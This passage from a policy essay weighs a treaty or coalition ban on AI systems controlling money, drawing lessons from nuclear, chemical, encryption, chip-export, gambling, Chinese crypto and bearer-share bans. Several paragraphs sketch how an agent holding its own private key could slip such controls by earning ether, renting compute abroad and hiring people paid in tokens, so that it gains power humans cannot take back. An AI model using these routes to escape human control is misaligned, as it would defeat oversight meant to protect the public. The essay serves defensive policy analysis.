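4. **Inspection.** Visiting experts could pick companies at random from a member's register and ask the named manager to stop a test payment. Public blockchains would let them check some movements of money without the member's permission.
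5. **Consequences.** A member that broke the rules should lose something by default, such as its exchanges' access to other members' banks. If every penalty needed a unanimous vote, the offender or one ally could block it.

Nobody with the power to negotiate such a treaty is known to have proposed one. Harari is the best-known advocate of a worldwide prohibition, but his position is less definite than some accounts suggest. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* attributes that call to an interview he gave at Davos. In a session there on 22 January 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, and added that if they failed to decide, others would decide for them. His argument supports national laws as much as a treaty.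 It also concerns personhood rather than control of money, so a treaty based on it would not affect Bruno.

Future of Citizenship objects that global bans are difficult and that Harari offers no other way to decide who is responsible for autonomous systems. Brakel thinks existing law settles this because it treats AI systems as tools and holds the companies that create them responsible. But it is difficult to hold an operator responsible if they live abroad.

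### Why a permissive country might refuse

Milei has already explained why his government might stay out. His Financial Times article was titled "Argentina invites AI to break free", and he promised to spare the industry "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). A country that stays out could also gain registrations in the competition LoPucki described.

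Suppose AI-run companies pay a total of $10 billion a year in fees and taxes wherever they register, and ten countries split that money equally, getting $1 billion each. If nine countries stop registering AI-run companies and the companies all move to the tenth, it gets all $10 billion. A treaty that covered only registration would therefore make refusing to join more attractive with every new member.

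Rules on payments have the opposite effect. If the nine countries contain 90% of the companies' customers and also refuse the companies' payments, the companies lose most of their business. If their fees fell in proportion, the tenth country would get $1 billion, no more than it had before. The treaty would then remove the reward for staying out, if the members could recognise the companies' payments.

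Harari argues that a permissive country would harm itself, warning that it could become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations governed the inhabitants. Governments that believed this would need less persuasion to join the ban. But a permissive country would collect fees in the first year, and the harm he predicts might come long after the politicians who collected them had left office. A government may also think he is wrong.

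### A worldwide ban or a ban in the main financial centres

A smaller agreement would not need every country's support. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, for example, could apply the same rules to their banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers. The table is based on the assumption that members of either agreement would enforce it seriously, but the FATF's record gives reason to doubt that they would.

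| Target | Worldwide ban | Ban in the main financial centres |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a bank or exchange account | Every supervised firm must limit it | Firms in member countries limit it, but it can use others |
| Agent with dollar stablecoins | Issuers can freeze them once someone finds the wallet | Much the same if the United States joins |
| Agent with ether in its own wallet | Can still pay willing sellers, illegally | Can pay sellers in other countries legally |
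| AI-run company | No member may register it | Can register elsewhere, but loses access to members' banks |
| Operator such as Bruno | Faces prosecution at home | Faces arrest only if he travels |

The FATF's list of its members and other jurisdictions with large cryptocurrency sectors covers about 97% of the world market. The list has 69 entries, including Argentina, Russia, El Salvador and the Seychelles, so a ban covering all of them would require something closer to a worldwide agreement than to an agreement among like-minded governments.

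US membership matters more than the number of members. Dollar tokens make up 97% of the value of stablecoins backed by ordinary currencies, and the most powerful sanctions also depend on access to dollars. Without the United States, the other financial centres could still police their own banks and exchanges, but they would have to ask the US government to freeze Bruno's USDC. US support is also uncertain, because Delaware is considering allowing AI-run companies and the Trump administration has been trying to remove state AI laws.

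If it included the United States, the smaller group could do a lot to reduce fraud and improve accountability. Most victims and large sellers eventually need a bank, and an agent without access to one would have to pay intermediaries to convert its tokens into usable money. The group could also protect its markets by refusing orders from unlicensed AI systems abroad.

It would do much less to prevent an AI system from gaining power that humans cannot take back. An agent in a permissive country could still earn ether, rent computers from a local company and hire people who accept tokens. The coalition would make these things more expensive without stopping them, and a system that can earn money continuously might be able to afford the extra cost.

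Against that danger, adding members to the treaty would help more than making its rules stricter. A treaty that covered only money no human can take back would require permissive governments to give up very little. Argentina's bill already requires the most autonomous companies to have a human legal representative, so Argentina could comply by giving that person the power to stop payments and recover the company's money. Argentina could still compete for AI businesses, and Bruno could keep his agent if he kept a copy of its key.

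## What earlier bans on technology and finance achieved

A treaty on money that no human can take back would need inspectors, which treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons have used for decades. Governments have also restricted exports of encryption and AI chips, payments to gambling sites, cryptocurrency, and shares without a named owner. Five questions apply to each of these bans: what it restricted, where a few firms or officials could stop the activity (its choke point), how anyone checked compliance, what happened, and how closely the case resembles AI control of money.

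### Nuclear material and chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its members. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, costly plants can produce, so the treaty has a physical choke point. Countries declare what they hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and filming storage areas. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

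The accounts use a unit called the significant quantity, roughly enough material for a country to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025).

In Iran this accounting was very exact until Israel began attacking the country's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on that date, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, or 98%. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The inspectors withdrew during the attacks, and Iran then suspended cooperation. A year later the agency could not say how much of the stockpile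 remained or where it was. Iran maintains that attacks and threats have made normal inspections impracticable. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that no technical or safety reason still prevented inspections.

Elsewhere the agency reached a conclusion for 179 of 190 states in 2025, according to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 63 that had accepted the same wider inspections, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. This difference matters because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons.

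A bank or a public blockchain can count money exactly, much as inspectors can weigh uranium. But a ban on AI control concerns who chose a payment, and ledgers don't record that. An agent can also copy a private key instantly and leave the original where an inspector last saw it. An owner's undeclared wallet would pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared sites and would be much easier to hide.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended use. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon, even if it is not on the convention's lists. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but illegal in an artillery shell. Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so they concentrate on stockpiles, listed chemicals and large plants. A plant that makes more than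 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year must generally be declared. The inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), planned 200 industrial inspections in 2025.

UNIDIR (2026) reports that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared weapons by August 2025, and that the United States finished last, in July 2023. That total excludes undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors could search more widely. OPCW (2026) reported in April that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

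The model clause works much like a ban by purpose, since a $40,000 payment is legal if a person approved it and illegal if an unlicensed AI system chose it alone. Acts can also be hard to classify under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use riot-control gas but prohibits soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from the US think tank FDD, says the OPCW concluded that Russia had used its own stockpiles against Ukraine. But the OPCW's published laboratory reports only identified riot-control gas in samples from Ukrainian positions and did not determine who had released it.

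The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' secrets.

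The contrast between the chemical and biological weapons conventions is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems, because chemical weapons were easier to inspect in the first place. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a sample too small to see. AI agents are more like microbes in this respect, because one copy of an agent or a private key is enough to make any number of others, and the equipment for copying them has many ordinary uses.

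### Encryption software and AI chips

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The control relied on American companies' dominance of the world software market. Companies could get approval fairly easily for software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

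Large companies such as Netscape complied, giving foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys and Americans one with 128-bit keys. But officials had little control over code once someone had published it. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case without charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of the products used strong encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

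Many websites still supported the weak keys after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick these sites into using export-grade encryption, which ordinary computers could break by then. The rule left people who had complied with it open to attack, while those it was meant to stop could get strong encryption by downloading PGP.

The encryption rules are strong evidence against trying to keep wallet software or agent programs away from the public, but weaker evidence against the rest of an AI ban. Officials were trying to deny foreigners encryption that any American could legally use, and they had no power over foreign users. A ban on AI control of money would apply mainly to a country's own residents, whom its courts can fine.

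AI chips should be easier to restrict than code, because they are physical objects, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Exporters have to vet their customers, and officials can visit a buyer to check whether the chips are at their declared location.

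Many chips reached China anyway. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody knew the number to within a factor of ten, even though Nvidia can count every chip it sells. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case in which a Texas company and its partners had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged three people with diverting American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and alleged that the group had set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to find. In an AI-run company, a nominee such as Maria would mislead auditors in the same way.

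Chinese companies have also rented computing time on restricted chips in other countries. This gave them control of the chips without title or custody, which a rule about exporting objects did not prevent. The US government has also weakened its own policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A state that earned fees from AI-run companies would have a similar incentive to weaken a ban on them.

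### Payments to gambling sites

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) of 2006 is the closest US precedent, because it uses payment firms to stop an activity that prosecutors could not reach directly. The Act forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets and requires banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking those payments. Mark (2006), in *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*, put the number of gambling sites outside US jurisdiction at about 2,300. The campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling's *UIGEA 2006 Fact Sheet* (2012) explains that the payment rules were mainly a way to act against these offshore operators.

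At first the ban seemed to work. Laffey (2008), in *Risky Business*, reports that US traffic to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month. Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange left the US market, and PartyGaming, the largest of them, lost 58% of its value in a day. The 14 listed firms that depended on American gamblers were worth £9.5 billion in June 2006 and about £3 billion a year later, though this slightly exaggerates the damage because another company had bought one of them. Payment companies suffered as well. The Green Sheet reports that Optimal Group, a Canadian payment processor, earned $27.6 million in the third quarter of 2007, down from $53.3 million a year earlier.

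Gamblers then moved to privately owned sites, and by June 2007 PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet had much more US traffic. New payment firms replaced those that had withdrawn, and the Act did not cover cheques. In October 2007 UltimateBet was still recommending Visa and Mastercard to its American customers. Before the Act, when the Justice Department began pressing card issuers in 2003 to refuse gambling payments, gamblers had similarly turned to e-wallets, which took money from a card or bank account and passed it on to the site.

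Laffey concludes that prohibition does not work, but he wrote in March 2008, before banks had to follow the detailed rules and before the largest prosecution. In April 2011 US prosecutors charged 11 people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, which by then also ran UltimateBet, and seized the companies' web addresses. The prosecutors alleged that the sites had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars left the US market and agreed in 2012 to pay $731 million. Full Tilt owed its players about $390 million but had only about $60 million in the bank. Its customers might have been safer with the London companies that the Act had driven out, because those companies had to publish audited accounts.

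The Act also had exemptions, including one for fantasy sports, in which players pick imaginary teams of real athletes. FanDuel and DraftKings built large businesses on that exemption. The model clause's exemption for small payments would likewise attract companies that design products to fit it and then lobby to raise the limit.

Card networks give gambling merchants their own category code, so a bank can refuse gambling payments without knowing anything about the gambler. Payment firms would not have this advantage under an AI ban, because whether a payment was legal would depend on who chose to send it. Even a payment to a legitimate bookshop could break the law if an AI system chose to make it.

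### China's ban on cryptocurrency trading and mining

China has gone further than any other large economy in restricting cryptocurrency. It closed domestic exchanges in 2017, and in September 2021 its central bank and nine other agencies declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, including those on foreign exchanges that served Chinese residents. The government could restrict trading through exchanges, banks and large payment apps, but mining needs different controls. Miners race to find a number that lets them add the next block of transactions to the blockchain, and the winner receives new bitcoin. They fill warehouses with specialised machines and use so much power that electricity companies and local officials can find them.

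Closing the exchanges greatly reduced visible trading. In 2018 China's central bank said that the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had fallen from over 90% to less than 1%. Part of that fall came earlier in 2017, before the closures, when Chinese exchanges began charging fees and much of the trading that had inflated their figures disappeared. Trading continued through private dealers and foreign exchanges. Chainalysis estimated that users in mainland China received $86.4 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that Binance's customers there traded $90 billion in May 2023 alone. The Journal's figure is so much larger because it includes futures and other trades made inside an exchange, which are not recorded on a blockchain.

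Researchers have measured mining more closely. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of the computing power devoted to bitcoin was falling sharply even before the crackdown of June 2021, from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The measured share then dropped to zero in July and August, as Forkast reports, and the United States took the lead, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*).

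By January 2022 China's share of Bitcoin mining was back up to 21.1%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which found a sudden increase in covert mining. The earlier figure of zero was probably inaccurate, because the centre located miners by their internet addresses, which they can disguise. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that most people in the industry accept that mining never entirely left China.

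Later figures come from a different company and are not strictly comparable. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, the third largest in the world. By early 2026 its share was about 12%, and ForkLog reports that experts linked a fall in China's computing power to raids on miners in Xinjiang in December. Enforcement may not fully explain the fall, because Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, finds that low profits have been pushing older machines offline worldwide and that investors are moving money from mining to AI.

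China therefore cut its share of mining to perhaps a quarter or a half of the earlier level. It had a powerful state and strict control of money leaving the country, and mining uses enormous amounts of electricity. An agent that makes payments through a model on someone else's server uses very little. Chinese officials also only had to establish that someone was using cryptocurrency, not whether a person or an AI had chosen the payment.

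### Shares that belonged to whoever held the paper

A bearer share belongs to whoever has the certificate. The owner can sell it by handing it over, and the company keeps no record of who owns it. This made bearer shares useful for hiding money from tax officials and creditors. They are the nearest older equivalent of a private key, which also gives control to whoever has it without anyone having to record a name.

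Countries began to abolish bearer shares under pressure from other governments and the FATF. Britain banned new ones in May 2015 and gave holders nine months to exchange theirs for registered shares. After that, companies had to ask a court to cancel the remaining shares and pay their value into court. Switzerland converted most remaining bearer shares in unlisted companies into registered shares in May 2021. Holders who had not identified themselves by the end of October 2024 lost their shares, though those who were not at fault can claim compensation. A US law of January 2021 prohibited companies from issuing bearer shares.

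Governments could enforce the ban through companies, because a share certificate is worth nothing unless the company pays dividends to its holder, counts the holder's votes and recognises a buyer. A government could therefore change the rights attached to every certificate without finding any of them. Compliance was also easy to check, because a company's articles and register show what kinds of shares it has issued.

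Abolition almost ended this way of holding shares in the main financial centres, but there is no known worldwide count of the hidden owners it exposed. Some owners will have registered their shares in the name of a nominee or a trust. The method should work for membership of an AI-run company and for stablecoins, whose issuers must recognise a token before anyone can exchange it for dollars. It cannot work for ether or bitcoin because they have no issuer.

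### The outcomes side by side

| What the ban restricted | Choke point | How officials check | What happened | Likeness to AI control of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material for weapons | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Weighing, seals, cameras | Conclusions for 179 of 190 states in 2025; Iran's 440.9 kg missing from view | Low: material is scarce and cannot be copied |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles and large chemical plants | Declarations and inspections | All 72,304 declared tons destroyed; Syria hid part of its programme | Medium: legality depends on purpose |
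| Biological weapons | None that inspectors can use | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme | Medium: easy to copy, with ordinary equipment |
| Exports of strong encryption | US software companies | Export licences | 805 foreign products by 1999; mostly lifted in 2000 | High for wallet software, low for owners' duties |
| Exports of AI chips to China | A few chip companies | Licences and visits to buyers | Perhaps 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 | Low: chips are scarce, but users can rent them |
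| Payments to gambling sites | Banks, card networks and listed gambling firms | Merchant codes and prosecutions | Traffic down 27% in a month, then a return to private sites; large prosecutions in 2011 | High, except that the recipient identifies the payment |
| Cryptocurrency in China | Exchanges, banks and electricity supply | Account monitoring and raids | Mining share 46%, then zero, 21% and about 12%; trading went underground | High for wallets, though officials need not identify AI |
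| Bearer shares | The company that issued them | Company registers | Nearly gone in the main financial centres | High for stablecoins and companies, none for ether |

### Few firms or many substitutes

The gambling Act worked first on firms that had a lot to lose, whether or not money passed through them. Gambling companies on the London Stock Exchange reacted fastest, since they had shareholders, published accounts and executives who travelled. US authorities had arrested two such executives at American airports that summer. Some payment firms also withdrew early because they feared prosecution. Traffic fell more than three years before banks had to follow the detailed rules. The Act is the best example for supporters of financial controls, who argue that such controls work because most money passes through a small number of firms, but its timing does not fit that argument well.

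Sceptics argue that controls fail as soon as a substitute avoids the regulated firms. Their evidence includes e-wallets, private poker sites, Chinese dealers and the North Korean hackers who kept using Tornado Cash under sanctions. But a substitute usually costs more or carries more risk, and some users give up. Chinese mining, for example, never regained its earlier share. A substitute can also grow, as PokerStars did, into a large firm with bank accounts and managers whom prosecutors can charge.

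What each substitute needs helps explain how earlier bans turned out. A poker site has to be visible to thousands of strangers, so the police can find it too. A bitcoin mine needs cheap electricity and warehouses. A copy of the encryption program PGP needed only a computer, and no government managed to recall it. An AI agent that holds its own key and buys computing power from a few willing sellers is closer to PGP than to a poker site, because it can stay small and doesn't need to advertise. An agent that sells to the public, or hires people who must pay rent in ordinary money, has to deal with firms and customers, which makes it easier to find.

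Whether a ban seems to have worked also depends on when someone measures the result. The gambling Act looked like a success after one month, a failure after a year and a partial success after five. If an AI ban has an expiry date, the legislature should decide in advance what it will measure and in which years, because otherwise supporters and opponents will each choose the figures that suit them.

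### Which conditions for success an AI ban meets

Coinbase, Circle, Visa and the large AI developers would have a lot to lose by defying an AI ban, because they have licences, investors and offices that regulators can visit. Most agents currently pay in dollar stablecoins, which the issuer can freeze. If the London gambling companies are a guide, many of these firms would stop serving illegal agents soon after the law passed, and some customers would then move to companies with weaker safeguards.

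A ban on AI systems controlling money would have no scarce input to monitor. Inspectors can watch uranium enrichment plants because there are few of them, but anyone can download a cryptocurrency wallet and a capable model. The most powerful models need many chips, so chip controls could slow the development of AI systems that might be dangerous, but they would not affect an existing agent that holds a private key.

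AI agents also have no identifying label like the gambling merchants' code. The separate login in the draft duties on banks would provide one, but only for agents whose owners declare them. Chip exporters similarly relied on buyers' declarations, and the dummy servers were allegedly meant to make false declarations look true.

Chemical weapons were easier to give up because most armies had found little use for them, and storing them was expensive and dangerous. Many businesses want agents that can make payments, and Delaware and Argentina hope to earn money from companies that use them. Rules on algorithmic trading allow the software, which firms also want, but require firms to test and limit it. Of the options for AI agents, a ban covering only money that no human can take back is most like the ban on chemical weapons, since few honest owners want to lose access to their own money.

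A drafter could also copy the deadline in the bearer share reforms. Holders had to come forward by then or lose the asset, so officials did not have to search for them. Paragraph 10 of the model clause does this for companies by dissolving those with no human owner. A federal law could extend it to stablecoins by requiring issuers, after two years' notice, to stop redeeming tokens held at any address that no identified person or company had claimed. Honest holders who missed the deadline would need a way to recover their money, as in Switzerland. Like letting only approved addresses hold stablecoins, the rule would reduce some people's privacy and lead others to switch to ether.
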